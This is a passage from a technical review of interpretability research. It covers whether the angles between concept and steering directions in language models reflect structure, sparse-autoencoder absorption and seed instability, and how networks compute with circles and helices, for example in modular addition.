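Golechha and colleagues also argue that whitening makes almost everything almost orthogonal. The reason is clearest when the space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. Let X be a table with one row for each of k words and one column for each of n dimensions. Leaving the mean aside, the covariance is XᵀX/k. Whitening multiplies each row by the inverse square root of this matrix, so the inner products between all pairs of whitened words are:

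X(XᵀX/k)⁻¹Xᵀ = kP

Here P is the projection onto the column space of X. (If n is larger than k, the inverse is a pseudo-inverse.) If the word vectors are linearly independent, the columns span all k dimensions and P is the identity matrix. Every word is then orthogonal to every other, and all have the same length, whatever the words mean.

In such a space, any invented hierarchy passes the test. Take a category of four words, "dog", "sandwich", "France" and "diamond", with a subcategory of just "dog" and "sandwich". If each word has its own axis and each category's vector is the average of its words:

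| | Vector |
|---|---|
| Category | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |
| Subcategory | (½, ½, 0, 0) |
| Step from category to subcategory | (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼) |

The inner product of the first and last rows is 0, as the theorem requires. The category and subcategory have a cosine of 0.71 simply because they share words. Park and colleagues subtract the mean before whitening, which gives any two words a cosine of −1/(k − 1) instead of 0, but the orthogonality between the averages stays exact.

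Real vocabularies have far more tokens than the model has dimensions. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so P has a rank of at most 2,048 and can't be the identity. Whitening still keeps the average overlap low. If the whitened word vectors have equal lengths, their typical cosine is 0.022, the same as for random directions. But this is an average over about 33 billion pairs, so 2,000 animal words could have cosines of 0.5 with one another and add only about 3% to the total squared overlap. Which words overlap depends on P, which in turn depends on what the model has learned.

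### Which results survive

Park and colleagues acknowledged that the first version of their paper lacked baselines, and they later added several. For the most useful baseline, they shuffled the word vectors, so that "dog" might get the vector for "diamond", and repeated the measurements.

| Finding in Gemma | Still there after shuffling? |
|---|---|
| Held-out words project close to 1 on their category's vector | No |
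| Sibling categories, such as mammal and bird, have similar vectors | No |
| A category and its subcategory have similar vectors | Yes |
| The step to a subcategory is orthogonal to the category | Yes |
| The same, with a separate 70% sample of words for each category | No (cosine about −0.2) |

The first two rows are good evidence of real structure. If whitening had made all words orthogonal, the vector for a held-out animal word would have an inner product of zero with ℓ_animal, as it roughly does after shuffling. In the trained model, words in the same category have similar vectors, and so do neighbouring categories.

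The orthogonality result is weaker. Park and colleagues read the last row as a sign that orthogonality reflects meaning, because separate samples break the link through shared words. But unrelated words would produce a cosine of about −0.2 anyway. If all words are orthogonal and the category has twice as many words as the subcategory, about 30% of the subcategory's sampled words are missing from the category's sample, and the expected cosine is −0.3/√(2 − 0.4), or −0.24. The real word vectors avoid this shift if the missing words resemble the sampled ones, and the held-out test had already shown that they do.

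Averages also satisfy a constraint that has nothing to do with language. If subcategories divide up all the words of a category, the differences between their averages and the category's average, weighted by size, add up to zero. The inner products of these differences with the category's vector, weighted the same way, therefore also add up to zero for any word vectors. So the test can only show whether some subcategories lie further along the category's direction than others, and the estimation method favours directions where they don't.

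Another baseline replaced the true parent category with a random one, which moved the cosine far from zero. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that this result is largely trivial. If the child vector c and the parent vector p are unrelated, (c − p)·p is about −‖p‖², because p appears in both vectors being compared. If c and p also have equal lengths, the cosine between c − p and p is about −0.71.

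Nava and Wyart applied the same cosine test to vectors built only from a formula for how co-occurrence falls with distance in WordNet. The vectors from categories to their subcategories were again nearly orthogonal to the category vectors. The order in which categories split in Gemma's word vectors also held without whitening, so whitening did not produce that part of the hierarchy. These results support the view that the hierarchy is real but that its near-orthogonality needs no explanation beyond co-occurrence.

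Neither side tested whether one feature influences another. The plant–animal calculation comes closest, but it concerns the last layer, where the model has only the word scores left to compute. Adding a vector there changes the log-odds between two words by the inner product of that vector with the difference between the two word vectors, so the change is the same in every context. This inner product is a virtual weight from a category to the output, and it does not show whether an "animal" feature in an earlier layer affects a "mammal" feature in a later one.

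Later work has done more to find new examples of these structures than to test what they do. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that vectors for related languages form triangles and tetrahedra roughly orthogonal to the direction for their language family. The earlier objection applies to these shapes too, but the distances between languages also reflect how similar the languages are, which random vectors wouldn't show. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the work to intermediate layers and to names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player".

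### Hierarchies made by sparse autoencoders

SAEs raise a separate problem, because their training can change which features seem to contain others. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a feature such as "mathematics" with narrower ones such as "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". Splitting is fairly harmless if one notices it, since the two features together identify tokens that start with either form of the letter. But how finely features split depends on the dictionary's size and sparsity, so splitting isn't evidence that the network has separate levels.

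Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a network represents "animal" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1), so a text about a cat gives (1, 0) and a text about a dog gives (1, 1). An SAE can describe both texts perfectly in two ways:

| | Separate features | Absorbed features |
|---|---|---|
| Write direction of "animal" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Write direction of "dog" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Active on the cat text | animal | animal |
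| Active on the dog text | animal and dog | dog |
| Cosine between the two | 0 | 0.71 |

Training penalises active features, so it favours the right-hand column, where the "dog" feature has absorbed the animal direction and the "animal" feature is inactive on the dog text. The "animal" feature can do this by reading along (1, −1), which gives 1 for the cat text and 0 for the dog text. Someone who labels this feature from its strongest examples would probably still call it "animal".

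The absorbed features have the same geometry as in Park and colleagues' theorem. The step from "animal" to "dog" is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), which is orthogonal to "animal". But the network's own two directions were already orthogonal, and the overlap comes from the SAE. Interventions on these features are also misleading. On the dog text, ablating the "animal" feature changes nothing, even if later layers use the animal direction, while ablating "dog" removes both concepts.

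Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a small experiment with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features were active independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could be active only when another was, the SAE absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one and left the other two intact. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

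In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one SAE feature responds to most tokens starting with "s" but not to "short", which activates a separate feature for that word. The "short" feature's cosine with a probe for "starts with S" was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect disappeared when the part along the probe's direction was removed before ablating, so that part accounted for the whole effect despite the small cosine.

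Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure used probably understates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature takes its place.

Sparsity can also erase the lower level of a hierarchy. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) compares giving k related concepts that are active together, such as "apple" and "pear", their own features with using one shared "fruit" feature. The shared feature gives a lower training loss when the penalty per active feature exceeds α²k/(k − 1), where α measures how much each fruit differs from the shared direction. For α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 with two active fruits but 0.28 with ten. In SAEs for Pythia-160M, the gap between the write directions of broad and narrow features followed the order the formula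 predicts. The sparsity penalty chosen for training therefore partly determines whether an SAE shows a family of concepts or one general concept.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) finds that when one SAE feature absorbs another, the two concepts usually overlap without one being a special case of the other. The SAE uses the more specific feature where both apply. Absorption is therefore not a good way to discover hierarchies. A feature can also fail to activate for other reasons. Absorption explained only seven of the 327 Indonesian verbs that a letter's main feature missed but a probe classified correctly.

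Co-activation is no more reliable as evidence of hierarchy. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a supposed parent feature was active almost every time its child was (a coverage score of 0.98), but the two features represented unrelated concepts.

### Different seeds, different features

Even two SAEs with the same size and training data can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared between random seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

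Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose write direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the original's. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. An older type of SAE had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

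The unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the space. Two SAEs can describe the same plane with different axes, for example (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one run and (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) in another. A fixed direction along (1, 0) then has a cosine of 1 with the closest feature in the first run but 0.71 in the second, although the network is the same. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data, where features confined to a plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

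In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across training runs, yet automated labelling still gave some features high scores. Stability is therefore a better filter than a plausible label when choosing which features' angles to interpret. But stability doesn't rule out absorption, because the sparsity penalty that causes absorption is the same in every run. A "dog" feature that has absorbed "animal" could reappear each time.

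## Does the angle between two directions predict the side effects of steering?

Researchers can steer along one direction and measure the effect on the behaviour that another represents, whichever method produced the two directions. Steering often changes more than the intended behaviour. For example, making a model more concise can also make it seem less expert. According to Ong and colleagues, researchers commonly check for such side effects by computing the cosine between a new steering vector and the vectors for other behaviours, assuming that a small cosine means a small side effect.

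One way of testing this assumption is circular. If researchers steer along v₁ with strength α and score the side effect by projecting the activations of the same layer onto v₂, the score changes by:

(h + αv₁)·v₂ − h·v₂ = α(v₁·v₂)

Suppose steering adds α times a direction of length 1 to an activation. The activation's projection onto a second direction of length 1 then changes by α times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. This is true in any network, even one with random weights, so measuring that change doesn't test whether the angle predicts side effects. A test has to measure something the network computes after the intervention, such as the words it outputs.

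### Changing the meaning of one word

The most favourable result for the cosine, from Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline's *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), meets this requirement. They built directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. Each direction is the average difference between the input embeddings of ten pairs of opposites.

They then moved the embedding of a word, such as "winter", along one scale by 35% of its length and rescaled the result to the original length. They asked the model whether it associated the word more with "kind" or "cruel". Their score was the probability of one answer relative to the other, averaged over ten pairs of opposites and both orders of the options. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind.

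In Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the average side effect rose roughly linearly with the cosine between the two scales. For the most closely aligned scales in the smallest model, steering along one changed answers on the other by about 10 percentage points. Llama and Qwen models showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns. These patterns don't follow from arithmetic alone, because the changed embedding passes through the whole network before the model answers.

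The set-up favours the cosine, though. The question contains the same opposites that define the target scale, so the model has to relate the altered word to those vectors. The direction it uses to read the target scale is therefore likely to be close to the scale's own direction, which is when a cosine gives the virtual weight. Averaging over 301 words also hides differences between inputs.

### Side effects among 67 behaviours

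Ong and colleagues tested more complex behaviours, such as refusing requests, asking clarifying questions and using analogies. For each of 67 behaviours, they built a difference-of-means vector in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and added it to every token at one middle layer. They used 96 prompts, from coding problems to borderline-harmful requests, and sampled four responses at each of five steering strengths.

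Another language model rated every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The side effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B is the average slope of B's rating against the steering strength of A, multiplied by the range of strengths used for A. The procedure took about 128,000 responses per model.

In each model, around 50 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. Of the pairs tested with these vectors, 33–50% showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007. A second language model largely agreed with the ratings, but the human evidence for them is weaker. One author rated 15 behaviours and agreed closely enough with the model on only four.

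Many side effects were asymmetric. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. These reversals are unlikely to be noise, because when Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, both signs reappeared in both halves for 95–100% of such pairs. Since the cosine is symmetric, predictions based on it must have at least one wrong sign for each of these pairs.

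To measure how well the cosine predicts side effects overall, Ong and colleagues left out one behaviour at a time and fitted a straight line from cosine to side effect using the rest. They then used the line to predict how steering the omitted behaviour affected each of the others, and how steering each of the others affected it. The table gives the share of the variance in side effects that these predictions explained.

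| Model | Raw cosine | Best variant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 6% | 22% (whitened) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1% | 23% (whitened) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 19% (raw) |

One variant of the cosine removes the component that all the steering vectors share. In Gemma-3-12B this raised the share of side effects explained from 1% with the raw cosine to 23%, but in Qwen2.5-7B it lowered the share from 19% to 3%. Because the best variant differs between models, choosing it requires measuring the side effects first.

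Asymmetry explains only part of this weakness. The antisymmetric part of the effects, which changes sign when A and B swap places, makes up 35–41% of their total squared size. A symmetric measure could therefore have explained up to about 60% of the variance, far more than any version of the cosine did.

A steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction also failed to predict its measured effect on refusals, the most important side effect to check for safety. Across steering vectors, the correlation between the two was between −0.10 and −0.02. A low cosine with the refusal direction is therefore not evidence that a vector will leave refusals unchanged.

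### Carrying the steering direction forward

Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast side effects without steering the model at all:

1. Collect 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary responses, and record the activations at the steering layer and at another layer four or five layers later.
2. Fit a linear map W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. They call this the propagation map.
3. For each behaviour j, train a linear probe r_j that predicts the behaviour's rating from the later activations.
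4. Forecast the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j as r_j·(Wv_i), where v_i is the steering vector.

This has the same form as a virtual weight along a path with a linear map, but Ong and colleagues estimated W from ordinary text instead of calculating it from the network's weights. If two features always occur together in that text, the regression can't show which of them the later layers respond to.

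The forecast can differ in the two directions because it uses the steering vector of one behaviour and the probe of the other. For example, let W be the identity matrix, and suppose that:

| | Steering vector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.5, 1) |

The cosine between the steering vectors for thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty is 0.6 regardless of which one is used to steer, but their side effects differ. Steering towards thoroughness raises the reading for disclosing uncertainty by 0.5, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty lowers the reading for thoroughness by 0.2.

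Ong and colleagues compared the methods by how well each ranked the side effects of a held-out steering vector. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. They cover the behaviours with reliable probes, which number 37 to 46 per model.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
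| Probe without the map | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe with the map | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

In the Gemma models, most of the gain over the raw cosine came from replacing the target's steering vector with its probe, whereas in Qwen2.5-7B all of the gain came from the map. The best forecasts scored less than half of what the reliability of the measurements would allow. On the full set of 67 behaviours, the scores fell to between 0.22 and 0.30, and in Gemma-3-12B the probe did slightly better without the map.

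The probes seem to be the main weakness. When Ong and colleagues steered the models and gave the probes the real change in activations, the scores hardly improved in two of the three models. When they fitted new read directions to the measured side effects of other steering vectors, the scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. So a direction that detects a behaviour in ordinary text can be a poor guide to how steering will change that behaviour.

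The cosine was much more useful for comparing a new vector with previously tested ones. Ong and colleagues forecast a new vector's side effects by copying those measured for the tested vector with the highest cosine to it. This gave rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.52, better than the propagation map. Using the average side effects of all the other vectors gave only 0.15 to 0.26, so the success isn't due merely to a pattern common to every vector.

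This fits the earlier result that features with close write directions have similar effects on whatever reads them both, even if neither affects the other.

### Predicting the sign but not the size

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered each of seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and accepting correction from humans, and measured the effect on the other six. This gives 42 ordered pairs, or 1,176 measurements across four models and seven depths. The added vector's length was always 20% of the typical activation length at that layer. The models chose between two answers, and the score was the change in the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour being measured.

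The cosine between two directions had an average rank correlation of 0.290 with the change in probability. To test this, Raj rearranged the seven behaviour labels in all 5,040 possible ways, and no other arrangement gave as strong a correlation as the true labels. When Raj compared only the absolute values, the correlation fell to 0.042, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A small example shows how both results can hold at once:

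| Cosine | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 |
| −0.1 | −0.03 |
| −0.3 | −0.01 |

The cosine correctly predicts the sign of every change, and its rank correlation with the change is 0.6. But in absolute value, larger cosines go with smaller changes, with a correlation of −1.

Ong and colleagues' data show the same contrast. In the 10% of its forecasts with the largest predicted effects, the raw cosine got the sign right 66–75% of the time. The propagation map got it right 68–78% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50–58% of the time.

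The cosine between two steering vectors predicts the size of side effects poorly, partly because it contains no information about how easily the measured behaviour changes. Some behaviours change easily whichever one is steered. In Ong and colleagues' experiment, the choice of measured behaviour alone explained 34–49% of the variance in the absolute size of the effects, while the choice of steered behaviour alone explained 5–15%.

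The effects in Raj's experiment may also have been too small to rank reliably by size. The average absolute change was 3.6 percentage points about 42% of the way through the models, but only 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other six depths. The differences between depths can't explain the missing correlation, because Raj calculated the correlation separately for each model and depth before averaging.

### How far the effects of an SAE feature spread

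Geometry might still help with the easier question of how many other features an intervention will disturb. Duan's steering experiment, with 300 SAE features in each of four models, also measured this, using a second SAE at a later layer to count the features that changed by more than 0.05. Duan then looked for properties, measurable without steering, that would predict this count or how consistent the effect was across inputs.

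One of these properties is crowding, the average absolute cosine between a feature's write direction and its nearest neighbours. The most informative single property differed between models:

| Model | Strongest predictor | What it predicted | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Crowding | Number of features disturbed | 0.47 |
| Pythia-70M | Size of the direct effect on word scores | Number of features disturbed | 0.39 |
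| Gemma-2-2B | Length of the read direction | Consistency of the effect | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Size of the direct effect on word scores | Number of features disturbed | 0.46 |

In GPT-2 Small, Duan also used geometry to pick 32 features that should steer cleanly and 32 that should not, then steered with both groups on new text. The first group disturbed 13% fewer features relative to the size of its effect on the output, and its effects on word scores were more consistent. In Pythia-70M, geometry alone barely predicted how many features an intervention would disturb (a rank correlation of 0.09).

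Part of the relation with crowding may follow almost directly from adding the vector, because the residual stream carries it forward to the later layer, where the second SAE reads it. If both SAEs have many directions close to that vector, many features will change even if the layers between do nothing with it. The consistency measure avoids this problem because it uses the model's word scores. Neither measure identifies which features affect each other.

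### Making the directions orthogonal

If overlap between steering vectors caused the side effects, removing it should reduce them. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this with vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits. They steered LLaMA-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down along each trait, and had a language model rate the responses from 1 to 5. They then repeated the experiment with vectors altered to be exactly orthogonal. These are the differences between steering up and steering down in LLaMA-3-8B:

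| Steered trait | Own change, original | Largest side effect, original | Own change, orthogonal | Largest side effect, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 | 2.9 | −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 | 3.2 | −3.1 |

The average size of the largest side effect fell only from 3.1 to 2.9, and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral-8B. The text also became less fluent. Side effects this large are close to the maximum possible difference of 4, so the steering was strong. An approximation based on small linear effects would be least reliable at such strengths.

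*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* likewise found that removing the overlap between trait vectors hardly changed behaviour. The Big Five vectors were already nearly orthogonal, while those for a less systematic list of traits overlapped considerably. How researchers choose and define traits can therefore affect the angles between their vectors.

Making two steering vectors orthogonal can increase a side effect. In the example with thoroughness, removing the overlap from the vector for disclosing uncertainty, (0.6, 0.8), leaves (0, 1) after rescaling. The probe for thoroughness is (1, −1), so steering now lowers its reading by 1 instead of 0.2. In the original vector, the part shared with thoroughness raised the reading by 0.6, which offset most of the 0.8 drop caused by the other part.

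*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that intervening on one direction can affect another even when the two are orthogonal. The paper introduced the term "representational independence" for directions where intervening on either leaves the other unaffected.

Steering along nearly orthogonal directions can also produce the same behaviour in different ways. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a Qwen model that could use tools or ask the user for help. The vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference had pairwise cosines of at most 0.086. All five, even the one for deference, made the model less likely to ask the user for help.

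Yap's measures exaggerate the similarity. The score for autonomy depends only on whether the model asks the user, so a model that stops using tools counts as autonomous. In the best setting for the risk-taking vector, the model made no tool calls in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering. Most of the vectors also came from different layers, which makes the cosines between them hard to interpret.

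Other nearly orthogonal vectors do seem to work independently. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering one personality trait changed that trait about 8.8 times as much as it changed others, with similar results at five layers. Bhandari and colleagues' vectors had large side effects even when they were exactly orthogonal, so near-orthogonality alone can't explain the independence in *PERSONA*.

Comparing vectors two at a time can also miss overlap with a larger group. For example, removing the component of (0.71, 0.71) along either axis leaves 71% of its length, but removing both components leaves nothing. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found a similar pattern for groups of vectors that change how models describe their own attitude to risk. The vectors based on risk dispositions kept 72% of their effect on average when the researchers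 removed one other group at a time, but only 7% when they removed all the others together.

### Why the tests disagree

| Test | What the researchers steered | Where | How they scored side effects | Result for the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozlowski and colleagues | The meaning of one word | Input embeddings | Choice between two opposites | Side effects rise with it |
| Raj | Seven behaviours | Seven depths | Choice between two answers | Some information about sign, none about size |
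| Ong and colleagues | Up to 52 behaviours per model | One middle layer | Ratings of free text | Explains 1–19% of the variance |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Five personality traits | Layers chosen by trait and prompt | Ratings of free text | Removing overlap helps little |

These experiments differ in several ways, and none of them changes one factor while keeping the others fixed, so the explanations below are plausible but untested.

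What the researchers steered probably matters most. Kozlowski and colleagues' scales all describe word meanings, and the model answers the same kind of question about each, so the targets are likely to be similarly sensitive. Ong and colleagues' targets range from the use of humour to the detection of harmful intent. These targets differ greatly in sensitivity, which a cosine can't reflect.

The effects in Raj's experiment were much larger at one depth than at the others, so similar cosines can go with effects of very different sizes. It also seems to matter whether all the vectors are added at the same layer. In a smaller experiment by Ong and colleagues, each of 26 behaviours was steered at its own layer, and the cosine had no predictive value. Mapping the vectors to a common layer before comparing them didn't help. That experiment also used fewer prompts and different steering strengths,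 so the separate layers may not be the only reason.

The scoring method can change the sign of an effect. On questions with two possible answers, Raj's vectors for hallucination generally worked as intended in both directions. But in free text, steering towards hallucination and away from it both raised the average hallucination rating, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. A linear forecast based on a cosine predicts opposite changes when the steering vector is reversed, so it can't fit both increases.

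## When does a network compute with the geometry itself?

The best evidence that networks use geometry comes from cases where the values of one quantity, such as the numbers from 0 to 112, lie along a curve, and the network gets its answer by moving along it. Besides finding the curve, researchers have to show that the network calculates with a point's position on it, so that shifting the point changes the output by a matching amount.

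### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out its method from the weights. The method is easier to follow with 12 hours:

1. Each number gets a point on a circle, with 30 degrees per hour. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 5 is at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−0.866, 0.5).
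2. The network combines the coordinates to get the point at the sum of the two angles.
3. It scores each possible answer by the inner product of this new point with the answer's own point.

Step 2 relies on two trigonometric identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 10 and 5, the first expression gives −0.433 + 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The new point is (0, 1), at 90 degrees, which is three o'clock. In step 3, the answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9 scores −1.

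A single circle separates neighbouring answers poorly, so the network adds up scores from several circles with different step sizes. Adding a second clock whose hand moves 150 degrees per hour raises the total score of the correct answer, 3, to 2, while the highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 5, get 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, and on one of them each step covered 14/113 of a full turn.

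Cosines matter directly in step 3 because they are the scores. Step 2 needs products of coordinates, which no linear path can compute. If the network computes the first identity, the identity's two products should have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. Nanda and colleagues measured coefficients of 44.6 and −43.6 on the circle just mentioned.

The five circles correspond to ten directions in the space of the network's 512 neurons. Keeping only these ten directions halved the already tiny loss. Removing them instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing.

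### One circle, several algorithms

Even when a network clearly uses a circle, the circle doesn't determine which algorithm it runs. Adding the points for 10 and 5 as vectors gives a vector at 225 degrees, halfway between them. Doubling that angle gives 450 degrees, which is again three o'clock. Some transformers use a method like this, called the "Pizza" algorithm in contrast to the "Clock" algorithm above. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that training settings can determine which mechanism a network learns.

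Researchers can also miss a circle by putting the numbers in the wrong order. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to have no simple structure when researchers analysed them with the waves that suit addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a simple structure by reordering the numbers. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. If the numbers sit on a circle in that order, multiplying by 3 always moves one step, and multiplying by 6 always moves three. Starting at 4 and moving three steps gives 3, which is 4 × 6 modulo 7.

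The method also appears outside transformers that process symbols. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures combined periodic features through these identities.

### Value-coding and presence-coding

On the clock, the points for 3 and 4 have a cosine of 0.87, which would be a very large overlap if "3" and "4" were separate features. Prieto and colleagues, who studied how word statistics produce circles, introduced a distinction that avoids this interpretation.

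A *presence-coding* feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether the current word is "cat". These features need no particular arrangement, and any pattern among them comes from correlations in the data and a shortage of dimensions. A *value-coding* feature is a number that a linear readout can recover, such as a coordinate, a sine or a cosine. Two value-coding features, the sine and cosine of an hour's angle on the clock, are enough to place every hour on a circle. The points for 3 o'clock and 4 o'clock are close because their sines and cosines are similar, and the circle involves no superposition.

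Prieto and colleagues tested this on modular addition and on a map task. In the map task, a small network had to give the direction from one US city to another, such as north-west from Denver to Seattle. The data covered the 1,000 most populous cities, and each pair appeared only once, so how often two cities appeared together couldn't reveal where they were. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98.

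They then removed parts of the embedding space and measured accuracy:

| Condition | Map directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 97.94% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding subspace kept | 93.16% | 93.99% |
| Value-coding subspace removed | 22.43% | 3.11% |

The subspace kept in the ablations had less than a tenth of the dimensions. Without it, accuracy on the map task was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. Removing the other dimensions lowered accuracy by about five or six percentage points, so they contribute something too. These ablations show that the network needs the subspace, but they don't test whether the arrangement of points within it matters. For modular addition, the evidence that the arrangement matters is the match with the trigonometric identities.

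### Number helices in language models

Language models that learn arithmetic from ordinary text also place numbers on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They described the activation for each number with a straight line plus four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and the line forms a helix with each circle.

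The circle with period 10 gives the last digit of a sum. For 37 + 5, the angles are 252 and 180 degrees, which add up to 72 degrees after subtracting a full turn. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 42. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 151.2 degrees, the position of 42 itself, but the neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees away.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the helix's prediction for the right one. They measured how much this raised the score of the right answer. They took the idea of inserting a fitted shape from Engels and colleagues, who had found that language models represent weekdays on a circle. In GPT-J, the largest effects at any layer were:

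| What they inserted | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The full activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Top principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The most informative comparison is with principal components, which by definition capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible for their number. The helix still restored the answer better, so it is closer to what later layers use. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, which shows that the helix doesn't succeed merely because it is flexible enough to fit anything.

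Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect it uses trigonometric identities, and say the Clock algorithm could be one of several methods the models use together. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

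The helix doesn't fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers. It restored less than the principal components did for division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. A shape that is the right description for one task can therefore miss something that another task uses.

### Comparing two curves with attention

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of a later component using a curve. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Suppose lines hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum." With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to work out these lengths itself.

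The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a winding curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. Line widths lie on a similar curve. Some attention heads compute how much space is left by comparing the current count with the line width, which the model stores at the previous line break.

If the matrix S in the attention score hᵢᵀShⱼ were the identity and the count and width curves were the same circle, the score would peak when the count equalled the width, which is too late to be useful. In what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, S rotates one curve relative to the other, so the score peaks slightly before the end of the line.

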